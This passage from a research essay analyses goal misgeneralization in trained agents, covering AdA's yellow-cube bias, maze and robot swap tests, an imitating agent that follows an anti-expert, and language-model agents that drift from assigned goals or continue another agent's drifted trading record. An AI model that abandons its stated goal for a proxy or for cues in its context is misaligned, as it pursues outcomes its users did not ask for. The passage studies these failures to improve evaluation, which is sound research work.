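To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three kinds of maze on a 13 × 13 grid. They first trained agents in the ordinary way, on levels drawn from a fixed distribution, and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. The last column shows roughly what share ordinary training needed to avoid goal misgeneralization.

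| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs one key for each chest. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that gathered all the keys wasted time. When training included too few distinguishing levels, agents earned a high return on the proxy goal and a low one on the true goal, as would be expected if they were competently pursuing the wrong goal. In CoinRun, 2% distinguishing levels had been enough to prevent most of the failure, so the share needed differs between environments.

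They then tried two methods that favour levels with high estimated regret. One was a version of PLR, and the other was ACCEL, which also makes random changes to the levels it keeps. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based agents generalised correctly with 1% distinguishing levels, a tenth of the share that ordinary training needed. When the researchers calculated the best possible return in each level and gave it to ACCEL, the method worked well in all three mazes, even with 0.001% distinguishing levels.

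Outside such small mazes, nobody can usually calculate the best possible return. The researchers instead used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated regret there.

PLR is also limited to replaying levels that training has already produced, so it cannot correct the agent if none of these is distinguishing. ACCEL can still succeed in that case if its changes can turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner.

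### What carries over to AdA

The mouse has one fixed goal and no goal input, but the same analysis applies to AdA if the stated goal counts as part of the level. A proxy goal for AdA might be to make the last product of the useful chain, whatever object the stated goal names. The generator builds only one useful chain per task, and that chain leads to the objects in the goal, so few if any generated tasks would distinguish this proxy from the true goal. The world with two cubes would distinguish them, because it has a chain to each cube. PLR only selects from the generated tasks, so it could not make up for a lack of tasks like this one.

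Even if the pool contained such tasks, AdA's version of PLR might pass over them, because it ranks tasks by prediction error instead of regret. If AdA always takes the black cube, it might accurately predict that this will earn 10 points when black is the goal and nothing when yellow is. In a task with a yellow goal, its regret would then be 10 but its prediction error would be zero, so the task would get a low score and PLR would be unlikely to select it. If AdA's predictions, like its actions, did not depend on the goal, it would expect 5 points every time and the errors would be large. PLR is therefore better at finding unexpected failures than predictable ones. Taking the yellow cube by chance could raise the task's score, because the reward would be unexpected.

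PLR also uses only the last trial of each episode. By then, AdA may have learned from its rewards which cube to take, so it could do well even if it ignored its goal input at first. XLand does meet one condition of the second theorem. The simulator calculates the reward from the stated goal, so the reward is correct even in unusual tasks.

### Direct tests on robots

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied the simplest of the three tests, a swap at the start, to four robot policies that follow written instructions. The policies were tested in LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated scenes in which a robot has to pick up a named object. With the original instructions, the policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts. The researchers then kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object that was also visible and within reach.

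| Policy | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |

The result was similar on physical robots. In six real scenes, π0.5 went for the newly named object in 10.8% of attempts and GR00T N1.7 in 4.2%.

The instruction did have some effect. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a random sentence, success in LIBERO-Object fell to between 49% and 87%. When the instruction named a new object, they could also identify that object from the policies' internal states with high accuracy. The policies had encoded the new instruction but still mostly acted on the old one, so the instruction did not fully determine what they did.

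LIBERO-Goal, another part of the same benchmark, fits the argument from varied goals. Its ten tasks share one scene and differ in what the robot has to do. With the correct instructions, the four policies succeeded in 97% to 98% of attempts, so in effect they passed a swap test among the ten goals they had trained on. With random sentences, they succeeded in 4% to 12%, about what guessing among ten tasks would produce. The policies relied heavily on the instruction when the scene did not show which task to do.

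A robot can also respond to a new instruction in the wrong way. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that π0.5 tends to reach for the place where the requested object stood during training. When the researchers moved the object, the network's attention followed it, but the arm usually did not. A good swap test should therefore vary the objects' positions as well as the goal. Otherwise, an agent that has learned to turn left whenever its goal names a yellow cube could pass without looking for the cube.

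These failure rates cannot be applied to AdA, because the robots learned from demonstrations, and many of their training scenes had only one task to learn. AdA practised on far more varied tasks and lost reward whenever it pursued the wrong outcome. But the robots scored near-perfectly under the original instructions despite their problem, so AdA could have a similar problem that doesn't show in its scores on tasks from its own training generator.

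## The yellow cube task and preferences learned in training

Two of AdA's probe tasks come close to a swap of the goal input at the start of an episode. They share one world with a black cube and a yellow cube. In "Object permanence: yellow cube" the goal is to find the yellow cube, and in "Object permanence: black cube" it is to find the black one. The target is visible from the starting point, but after a short walk the path forks, and by then the cube is out of sight. The yellow cube is to the right and the black cube to the left. (Object permanence is the understanding that a thing still exists when nobody can see it.)

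Neither task has production rules, so AdA has no hidden dynamics to discover. It only has to use its goal input, remember where the right cube was, and walk there.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that, with few trials, AdA scores lower when the goal is the yellow cube than when it is the black one. The paper plots these scores as curves without giving figures. More trials seem to narrow the gap. Averaging over 50 runs reduces the standard deviation of a task's score from as much as 0.43 to at most 0.06, so a clear gap is unlikely to be due to chance. According to the project website, when the goal is the yellow cube, AdA tends to explore only the left path for several trials and earns nothing.

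A single demonstration corrects this. An expert controls the player for the first trial and walks to the yellow cube while AdA receives the observations. When AdA takes over in the second trial, it reliably goes to the yellow cube. Demonstrations from a person and from the specialist version of AdA both worked. After the human demonstration, AdA scored close to the maximum, higher than the person had.

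### What could send AdA to the left

The Adaptive Agents Team suggests that AdA acquired a bias in training, either for black cubes or for objects on its left. The black cube is on the left in both tasks, so they cannot distinguish between the two biases.

A preference for black cubes would be goal misgeneralization, because the reward in training was correct and AdA competently reaches a cube, but the wrong one. A preference for whatever object is on the left would count too, like the CoinRun agent's preference for the end of the level. A habit of turning left at forks is harder to classify. If AdA turned left and then wandered past the cube, a fixed response to forks would explain its behaviour better than any goal. A goal would be the better explanation if it found its way around obstacles to reach the left-hand object.

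AdA may instead have lost track of the yellow cube, which would be a capability failure. It starts each trial facing a random direction, so it may not see the cube unless it looks around. An agent that doesn't know where its target is has to guess, and AdA may usually guess "left". Guessing left would also succeed in the black cube task, so AdA's higher score there doesn't show that it remembers anything. Its failure at the long navigation task, where the target also disappears from view, fits this explanation. But that path is long and winding, so AdA could have failed there because of poor navigation rather than poor memory.

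Exploration, which would be neither kind of failure, can explain only AdA's first wrong turn. A player who doesn't know where the cube is can reasonably try the left path first, but should then try the right path, as an ideal learner does in Two Doors. AdA keeps going left for several trials without reward, even though its memory covers at least six trials and the earlier attempts should still be available to it.

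The explanations can also combine. AdA may have a weak preference for the left or for black, which decides its path only when it has forgotten where the target is. A user could work around such a preference by keeping the target in view. A preference that overrides the goal even when both cubes are visible would be much more serious.

The demonstration doesn't settle why AdA goes left, because it supplies everything AdA could have been missing: the location of the yellow cube, a route that turns right, and a reward for reaching yellow. The result does show that AdA can make the walk, and that one trial of evidence is enough to outweigh whatever sends it left. In Spacer Tool, by contrast, a demonstration made no difference.

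AdA's goal input still determines what it pursues here if it is looking for the yellow cube in the wrong place, but not if it is pursuing the black cube for its own sake.

### Control tasks that would decide

To separate colour from side, DeepMind could swap the two cubes and run both goals again. Here is the path each kind of agent should take in its first trial:

| Position of black cube | Goal | Follows the goal | Prefers black | Prefers left |
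|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (existing task) | Black | Left | Left | Left |
| Left (existing task) | Yellow | Right | Left | Left |
| Right | Black | Right | Right | Left |
| Right | Yellow | Left | Right | Left |

Real behaviour may mix all three, so it helps to estimate how strong each influence is. A simple model adds them up:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = \lambda + \beta c + \gamma g.$$

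Here $c$ is $+1$ if the black cube is on the left and $-1$ if it is on the right, and $g$ is defined the same way for the cube named in the goal. The coefficients $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how strongly the agent favors the left side, black cubes and the cube named in the goal, respectively.

In the existing tasks, $c$ is always $+1$. The log odds are $\lambda + \beta + \gamma$ with the black goal and $\lambda + \beta - \gamma$ with the yellow goal. Half their difference gives $\gamma$, and half their sum gives $\lambda + \beta$. More runs of these tasks cannot separate $\lambda$ from $\beta$.

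Suppose that AdA went left in 98% of runs with the black goal and 80% with the yellow goal (these numbers are invented). Then $\gamma$ is about 1.25 and $\lambda + \beta$ is about 2.64. Now suppose the yellow cube is on the left and is the goal. AdA should go left 98% of the time if its bias is entirely towards the left, but only 20% of the time if the bias is entirely towards black.

The model also shows how strong the goal's influence has to be. For AdA to take the correct path at least 95% of the time in all four tasks, it must satisfy

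$$\gamma \ge |\lambda| + |\beta| + \log 19,$$

where $\log 19$ is about 2.94.

Swapping the cubes doesn't change the terrain, and the left path might be easier to see or enter. Mirroring the whole world would test for that. Two arrangements of the cubes, two versions of the terrain and two goals would make eight tasks. To test memory, the designers could then lower the terrain so that both cubes remain visible at the fork. If the errors disappear, AdA had probably lost track of its target, though a weak preference may have determined its guess. If they persist, it has a preference strong enough to override the goal.

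Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, offer a systematic way to combine such results. In one of their examples, a reward is behind one of three walls. An agent may fail because it does not understand that the hidden reward still exists, forgets which wall conceals it, or cannot reach it. If the same agent does well on other tasks that require memory and navigation, its failure suggests that it lacks object permanence.

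Their method predicts success from the features of each task and the agent's estimated abilities and biases. Burden and colleagues applied a version of it to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in a simulated 3D arena, using results from 69 tasks. This version estimates each agent's navigation ability, visual ability, left–right bias and unexplained variability. It multiplies the bias by the reward's horizontal position, so a leftward bias raises predicted success when the reward is on the left and lowers it when the reward is on the right. The method suits AdA because it can profile an agent from that agent's results alone, and DeepMind trained only one full-size single-player version.

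### Preferences that depend on chance

Saying that AdA "prefers black" may not describe what it responds to. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the agents could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem, as if colour mattered more to them than shape.

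Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. In one experiment, they trained 100 that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most of these agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred it, while others still chose the gem.

Images encode yellow as a combination of the red and green channels, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on the green channel will also respond to a green line. The apparent preference for shape was largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel, although an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

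AdA might be responding to darkness rather than the colour black. Tests with purple cubes would help show whether AdA ranks all three colours or singles out one.

The training seed also affects which objects an agent prefers. DeepMind's five smaller agents with different seeds had similar overall scores, but that does not show that they had similar preferences. Most of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained were good at reaching objects, whichever object they preferred. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Several full-size versions of AdA trained with different seeds might likewise adapt equally well but turn different ways at the fork.

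### How early goals persist

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how preferences form when an agent trains on one goal after another. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The researchers trained one agent for each of 12 objects, then trained copies of each on a second object. This gave 108 agents for the main analysis, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

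They then offered each agent pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never met. There were 276 such test environments, one for each pair, and every agent played 100 mazes in each. To summarise the choices, Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ for each agent, as in chess ratings:

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of each agent's pairs. The scores then correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in an average of 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. This average comes from a larger set of almost 300 agents, some of which had also trained with distractors. Nothing in training required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently, but they largely did.

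That figure measures how well an agent's choices predict its other choices. Predicting an agent's choices from its training history alone is harder, and Brown and Young built a second model to do it. It assigns a value to every colour and shape, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal object raises the values of its features until the object reaches a target value.

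A simplified example shows how an early goal can persist. Suppose that all values start at zero, the target is 2, and every feature is equally easy to learn. Training on a blue diamond gives "blue" and "diamond" a value of 1 each. The agent then trains on a blue cross, which already has a value of 1 because it is blue. Only 1 more is needed, so "blue" rises to 1.5 and "cross" to just 0.5:

| Feature | After the blue diamond | After the blue cross |
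|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 1.5 |
| Diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.5 |

Given a red diamond and a red cross, this agent would prefer the diamond, although its latest training rewarded it for reaching a cross.

The trained agents behaved in much the same way. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross, kept a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds. Another, trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

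In the full model, some features are easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% on a measure that leaves out how often an agent reaches neither object. Brown and Young calculated these figures on the same agents they used to fit the model, but its prediction error hardly rose when they tested it on agents they had left out. A version that used only the last training goal did clearly worse. A version that used both goals but not their order did almost as well as the full model, so the content of early training mattered more than its place in the sequence.

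These results give no reason to expect a general preference for black. Black was the weakest feature in the study, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so they could not directly measure the effect of the seed.

More importantly, their agents had no goal input, so the only way to give one a new goal was to retrain it. The study therefore shows how preferences form and persist, but not whether a stated goal would override them.

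### Could AdA have inherited its preference?

The source of AdA's bias is unknown. The task generator drew goals uniformly, so black cubes should have been the target about as often as yellow ones in the pool of training tasks. PLR may have changed this balance when it selected tasks, or the bias may have come from the random seed. AdA could also have learned it from its teacher during distillation.

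The distillation loss has this form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}^t = \sum_{i=0}^{4} \mathrm{KL}\left(\tilde\pi_0^{\,t+i} \,\|\, \hat\pi_i^{\,t}\right).$$

Here $\tilde\pi_0$ gives the teacher's action probabilities and $\hat\pi_i$ gives AdA's predictions. The loss reaches zero only when the two match, so minimizing it trains AdA to copy the teacher's quirks as well as its skills. If the teacher usually turned left at the fork with a yellow goal, the loss would push AdA to do the same.

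AdA also learned from its own rewards during distillation, and it trained for another 96 billion steps afterwards. This training should have removed any inherited preference that often lowered its reward. A preference that matters only when AdA has lost track of its target would lower reward much less and might remain.

Brown and Young's findings make it plausible that an old preference could survive later training, but AdA was trained differently. In Brown and Young's main analysis, the second stage contained only the new goal object, so an agent lost nothing by continuing to value the old one. AdA trained on many tasks with several objects, where going to the wrong one wasted time.

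DeepMind's team did not test whether AdA inherited preferences from its teacher. Researchers could start by running the teacher on the eight control tasks. If it shows no bias, AdA probably acquired its own later. If it shows the same bias, AdA may have inherited it, or both networks may have learned it separately from the same kind of training. To find out which, researchers could train one teacher with a left bias and another with a right bias, then use each to teach several otherwise identical students. If the students still share their teacher's bias at the end of training, distillation can pass on a preference that later rewards do not remove.

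## Rewards and demonstrations as competing evidence about the task

AdA's memory holds clues about hidden rules, but it also records which outcomes earned reward and, after a demonstration, what an expert did. Both records are evidence about what AdA should achieve, as is the goal input. During training, the rewards always agreed with the goal input, so AdA never had to choose between them.

### Why a success can make the goal redundant

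The argument that adaptation could weaken a stated goal runs as follows:

1. AdA observes its last reward at every step.
2. It earns reward exactly when the goal condition holds.
3. The goal, the rules and the starting layout stay the same for the whole episode.
4. After a first success, doing the same thing again will therefore earn reward again.
5. A policy that follows the goal until its first success and then repeats whatever paid can score as well in training as one that follows the goal throughout.

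If AdA picks up the black cube in the second trial of Wrong Pair Disappears and earns reward, then "hold a black cube" and "do what earned reward last time" lead to the same actions in the third trial. Training rewards actions, so both policies receive the same reward. They would act differently only if the goal changed mid-episode or the reward contradicted the goal, and AdA's training included neither case.

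During training, AdA probably began many trials with a success already in memory. If episodes of one to six trials were equally frequent, 15 of every 21 trials would come after the first trial of an episode, and AdA earns some reward in the first trial of most test tasks.

There are good replies to this argument. Before its first success, AdA has no record of what earns reward, so it needs the goal to guide its search. Training therefore preserves the parts of the network that use the goal, and they can keep working in later trials with no added burden. The goal also arrives with every observation, whereas AdA has to retrieve a past success from memory. Finally, nothing in training rewards AdA for dropping the goal, and the argument shows only that training would not penalise it for doing so.

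The goal can also help AdA improve on its first success. Suppose the goal is for a black cube to be near a yellow sphere, and AdA first earns reward while pushing the two together. AdA can tell from the goal that a distance of one metre is enough, so it can stop pushing sooner next time. But it could also learn this from its rewards, which begin as soon as the objects are close enough.

What should an ideal learner do if the two disagree? Suppose the goal input specifies a black cube, but the agent earns reward for holding a yellow one. Either the goal input is wrong or the reward is. Let $w$ be the prior probability that the goal input is wrong and the yellow cube is the real target. If the goal input is right, let each step with the yellow cube produce a false reward with probability $b$, independently of the others. After $m$ rewarded steps, the odds that the goal input is wrong are

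$$\frac{w}{1-w} \times \frac{1}{b^m}.$$

With $w$ at one in a million and $b$ at one in ten, the odds that the goal input is wrong are even after six steps. After 13 steps, which take AdA less than two seconds, they are ten million to one. But a faulty reward signal might also stay faulty for the whole episode. If the probability of that is $f$, the odds remain close to $w/f$, however long the agent holds the yellow cube.

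An agent that assumes errors are independent would soon abandon its stated goal, but one that expects a lasting fault would not. AdA's training included neither kind of fault, so it gives no basis for choosing between these assumptions. DeepMind has published no experiment in which AdA's rewards conflict with its goal or the goal changes mid-episode, so the redundancy argument is untested.

### What AdA learned from demonstrations

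A demonstration shows AdA a success that it did not have to find itself. The Adaptive Agents Team tested whether AdA could use demonstrations by repeating the procedure from the yellow cube task on all 30 single-player probe tasks. An expert, usually the specialist version of AdA, played the first trial, and AdA played the rest. AdA had never trained with demonstrations.

On the median probe task, AdA scored higher after a demonstration than without one, whatever the number of trials. It did not match the expert, however, and its score fell when it took over in the second trial. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that a demonstration lowered AdA's performance on only one of the 30 tasks. The effect varied widely:

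| Task | What the solution requires | AdA after the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Hold Up High | A short path to an object on a plateau | Finds the object more successfully |
| Match Colours | One rule | Triggers the right rule at once and gets a perfect score |
| Irreversible Production | Three rules, with the objects for the last one close together | Behaves optimally |
| Destroy to Protect | Destroying one object before creating another | Does not appear to remember the destruction |
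| Three Steps | Three rules | Remembers some of the rules and keeps exploring |
| Small Workstation | Five rules and careful handling | Remembers some of the rules and knocks objects out of place |
| Find the Cube | A long, winding path | Does not improve |

The number of rules explains much of the pattern. AdA usually benefited from a demonstration when the solution needed one or two rules, but tended to lose part of a longer chain. The layout also mattered. In Irreversible Production, a convenient arrangement of objects made three rules manageable. In Small Workstation, AdA bumped into objects that the expert had left undisturbed. This put AdA in situations the demonstration had not covered, so remembering the expert's moves was no longer enough.

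For Find the Cube, the team suspects that the demonstration was too long for AdA's memory. Each layer can directly look up only the last 300 steps. If the trials last 300 steps, 100 steps into the second trial AdA can directly look up only the demonstration's steps from 100 onwards. That is enough if AdA keeps pace with the expert, but if it falls behind, it can no longer directly look up the steps it needs. The team did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that AdA benefits from a longer memory even when a shorter one could hold the whole episode.

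Some failures had little to do with length. In Antimatter, the goal is to keep black and yellow spheres out of each other's line of sight. AdA learned from the demonstration that the spheres destroy each other when they touch, but the team did not see it immediately hide the remaining spheres from one another. AdA could reproduce the event it was shown, but it apparently did not pick up the subtler idea of arranging objects to block a line of sight.

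The team also tested AdA with human demonstrations on six tasks. AdA came close to the best possible score in Hold Up High and in the yellow cube task, where the demonstration corrected its tendency to go left. It still failed in Spacer Tool, Transform to Transport and the version of Find the Cube in which the target is visible at the start. The team concludes that a demonstration did not give AdA abilities it lacked, and suggests that these tasks may be too different from its training.

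These experiments cannot show whether a demonstration can override AdA's stated goal, because the expert always pursued that goal. When AdA copied a successful expert, it might have been learning how to reach its goal or adopting whatever outcome the expert reached.

The earlier world with two cubes could separate these possibilities. AdA's goal would be to hold a black cube, but the expert would use the purple sphere to make a yellow one, which earns nothing. If AdA follows its goal, it should learn that the purple sphere is the wrong choice and find the black cube sooner. If it copies the expert, it should make a yellow cube too. A second version could reward the expert for the yellow cube, so that both the demonstration and the reward conflict with the goal.

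### An agent that followed a misleading partner

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind on another DeepMind agent in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*. They trained the agent to learn from a partner in a simulated 3D world called GoalCycle3D, where it has to visit coloured spheres in a repeating order that changes from episode to episode. The agent is not told the order, but it can experiment or watch an expert bot that knows it.

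Entering the correct next sphere earns a reward of 1, and entering a wrong one costs 1. The first sphere always counts as correct. The order also works in reverse, so with $n$ spheres a random guess at the order succeeds with probability

$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!}.$$

With five spheres, that is one chance in 12. The agent received no reward for following the bot, but copying it was a good way to earn reward. The bot sometimes disappeared during training, so the agent also had to remember the path. An additional loss trained the agent to predict where the bot was, which helped it notice the bot.

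The agent learned to imitate the bot very well. In a test of 1,000 trials, the bot demonstrated one of the two correct directions, and the agent took the same direction in every cycle it completed. But it copied bad demonstrations just as closely. When the bot followed a wrong path and then left, the agent kept following that path.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, examined this failure in more detail. In 32-by-32-metre worlds with five spheres, they paired the agent with an expert, a randomly moving bot, or an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next, using 100 random seeds for each pairing. The agent followed the anti-expert and scored far worse than a random policy would. It observed its past rewards, so in principle it could have noticed that it lost a point on almost every visit.

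The agent still moved skilfully around obstacles while following the anti-expert. When Shah and colleagues instead turned its observations upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the world and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. Following the anti-expert was worse, because doing nothing or moving at random usually earns a total reward of 0 or 1. A less skilful agent would have reached fewer wrong spheres, which fits Ngo and colleagues' warning that measures that normally improve generalisation can be harmful when an agent has the wrong goal.

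The agent may well have lacked a good method of exploring to find the right order by itself, since Bhoopchand and colleagues found that it could not solve the task without a partner. This matters because Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of the intended task, by which they mean that a little extra training would be enough for it to succeed. But even without finding the order, the agent could have stopped following and avoided further losses by staying away from the spheres, and it did not.

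Its training helps to explain why it depended so much on its partner. Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much the expert improved the agent's score with

$$\mathrm{CT} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E},$$

where $E$ is the expert's score and the $A$ terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, never, or for the first half of the episode. An agent that follows well but remembers nothing gets about 0.75. One that also remembers the path gets about 1, and one that makes no use of the expert gets about 0.

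In a small, empty world with four spheres, this measure rose to nearly 1 and later fell towards 0, while the agent's score kept increasing. The agent had first learned to follow its partner, then to remember what the partner had shown it, and finally to discover the order of the spheres by experiment. The final agent never reached this last stage. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) describes an automatic curriculum that made the worlds harder when the measure rose above one threshold and easier when it fell below another. For the final agent, this kept the measure between about 0.75 and 0.85, so the agent kept training on tasks where it relied on its partner.

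The experts in training were also nearly perfect, so the agent had no incentive to learn when not to follow one. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with a wider range of partners, including some that are unreliable or have different goals. A similar remedy worked in CoinRun. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level, an agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

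Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of the other examples in *Goal Misgeneralization* were designed to produce the failure, so these examples are weak evidence of how often it happens. The imitating agent is better evidence because its designers were trying to build a good imitator and discovered the problem afterwards.

Unlike this agent, AdA has a goal input, and its single-player version never trained alongside an expert, so it had no reason to learn that a partner's path is always right. The case still supports one premise of the redundancy argument, that an agent can rely on one of two cues that always agreed in training and disregard the other when they conflict. This agent disregarded reward, which shows that an agent that observes its rewards does not necessarily let them override other cues. AdA might also keep following its goal when the rewards contradict it.

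### When an action is evidence about the task

The imitating agent treated its partner's choices as evidence of the correct order, which is reasonable if the partner knows the order. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses what goes wrong when a model treats its own choices as evidence too.

In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that the player opens. If the model sees the expert open box 1, it can correctly conclude that the prize is there:

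$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{1 \times \frac{1}{2}}{1 \times \frac{1}{2} + 0 \times \frac{1}{2}} = 1.$$

Now suppose the model has to choose a box without evidence of where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it then updates its probabilities as though the expert had chosen, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, even if the prize is in the other box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model should still give each box a probability of 1/2, because a random choice contains no information about the prize.

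The correct update treats the model's own action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$. After an action and its result $o$, the two updates are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

They differ only in the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, how likely an expert would be to choose $a$ if $\theta$ were true. This factor belongs in the calculation when an expert chose $a$, but not when the model did.

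The mistake can outweigh bad results. In another example, one of five arms pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. The correct update divides the odds that arm 3, rather than arm 1, is the best by three. But if the model treats its pull as an expert's, it also multiplies those odds by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. The odds then double, so every failure makes the model more confident in arm 3.

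In one run that Ortega and colleagues show, a model with this fault pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although only five rounds gave a reward. It never tried the best arm. A model with the correct update explored more and found the best arm in all three runs shown.

Whether a demonstration should change an agent's beliefs in this way depends on who acted and what they knew:

| Who acted | What the choice itself reveals |
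|---|---|
| The agent | Nothing new about the task |
| An expert who knows the task | Which action is probably right |
| A player who knows no more than the agent | Nothing new, though the result may be informative |
| An anti-expert | Which action is wrong |

An ideal learner that recognised the anti-expert would therefore benefit from watching it. The imitating agent correctly treated its partner's choices as informative but misinterpreted them, which is a different mistake from self-delusion.

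In single-player training, every action in AdA's memory was its own, so it was right to learn only from results. If AdA treats a demonstration the same way, it learns what the expert's actions caused and which outcomes earned reward, but infers nothing from the expert's choice of those actions. Results alone provide enough information for most of the probe tasks, so AdA's success with demonstrations doesn't show whether it also treats an expert's choices as evidence about the task.

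A shortened demonstration could reveal whether the agent assumes the expert knows the task or learns only from results. In 3 Spheres Jumbled, the expert could walk towards the correct sphere, with the trial ending just before it picks the sphere up. In the next trial, the agent should go to that sphere if it assumes the expert knew which one was correct, but should still be guessing if it learns only from results.

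AdA's own training should discourage self-delusion, because AdA learned from the rewards its actions earned and would have lost reward by becoming convinced that its guesses were right. During distillation, a teacher also guided AdA, but it saw no more of the rules than AdA did. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem largely disappears when the observations identify the task, as they would in XLand if all the rules were visible.

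The difference between observing and intervening also affects how to test a goal input. XLand's generator builds the rules around the goal, so the goal was evidence about the hidden rules during training. When an experimenter changes the goal by hand and leaves the rules alone, the new goal is not evidence about those rules, but AdA might still search for a rule that doesn't exist. The experimenter could then mistake a wrong inference about the world for poor use of the goal. An experimenter can avoid this mistake by making the rules visible and checking that both goals are reachable.

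### Instructions and context in language models

A language model working on a long task faces a similar conflict. Its instruction usually stays the same while its context fills with examples, results and records of earlier actions. Any of these can suggest a different task from the one it was given.

Shah and colleagues produced a simple case with Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They asked it to evaluate expressions such as "x + y − 3" and to request the values of any unknown variables. The prompt included a written description of the task and ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. They then tested it on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

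Gopher asked suitable questions when there were one or three unknowns. When there were none, it asked redundant questions before answering, such as what the value of 6 was. According to the written description, it should have given the answer once all the values were known, but every example included a question before the answer. The model's behaviour fitted the examples better than it fitted the description.

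Researchers use the term "goal drift" when an agent departs from its assigned goal during a long task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to cases where a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. For instance, an agent that verifies answers for a team may accept only those that are beyond all doubt. It does its own job strictly but may prevent the team from ever finishing. Drift is harder to notice because each step can look reasonable on its own.

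*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a more direct conflict between instructions and context. The researchers told language-model agents to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models kept to this goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, these models often continued the drift and failed to return to their assigned goal.

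This resembles the missing test of AdA, in which an expert demonstrates the wrong goal in the first trial. The trading agents had access to the stated goal throughout, but they often followed an example of different behaviour instead. The result does not transfer directly to AdA, because language models learn from large amounts of human text, in which earlier passages are usually a good guide to what comes next. AdA had no comparable reason to continue someone else's behaviour.

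The models might have treated the weaker agent's decisions as evidence of what the user really wanted, or they might have just continued the pattern in the text. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling the models that the earlier agent had made mistakes. A model that had inferred the user's wishes from those decisions should then return to its assigned goal, while one that was continuing a pattern might not. Researchers could also remove the earlier decisions and show only the resulting portfolio, to test whether the record of actions itself causes the drift.

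The researchers found that ambiguity in the prompt sometimes contributed to drift. They also found that a model's ability to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which some instructions take priority over others, was a poor predictor of how well it resisted drift. A model can therefore choose correctly between two conflicting instructions and still abandon its instruction when the conflicting evidence is a record of what an agent did.

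## Agents that must infer the goal as well as the rules

Unlike AdA, an agent that isn't told its goal has to infer it from its rewards, and the same rewards often fit several goals.

### One reward, several goals

Suppose someone blanks out AdA's goal input, and all AdA knows is that it earns reward while holding a black cube. The goal may be to hold the cube, but a player that carries a cube also sees it and stays close to it, so the goal could be either of those. It could even be a negated goal, such as keeping the cube away from a yellow sphere on the other side of the world. AdA could tell these four apart with two experiments:

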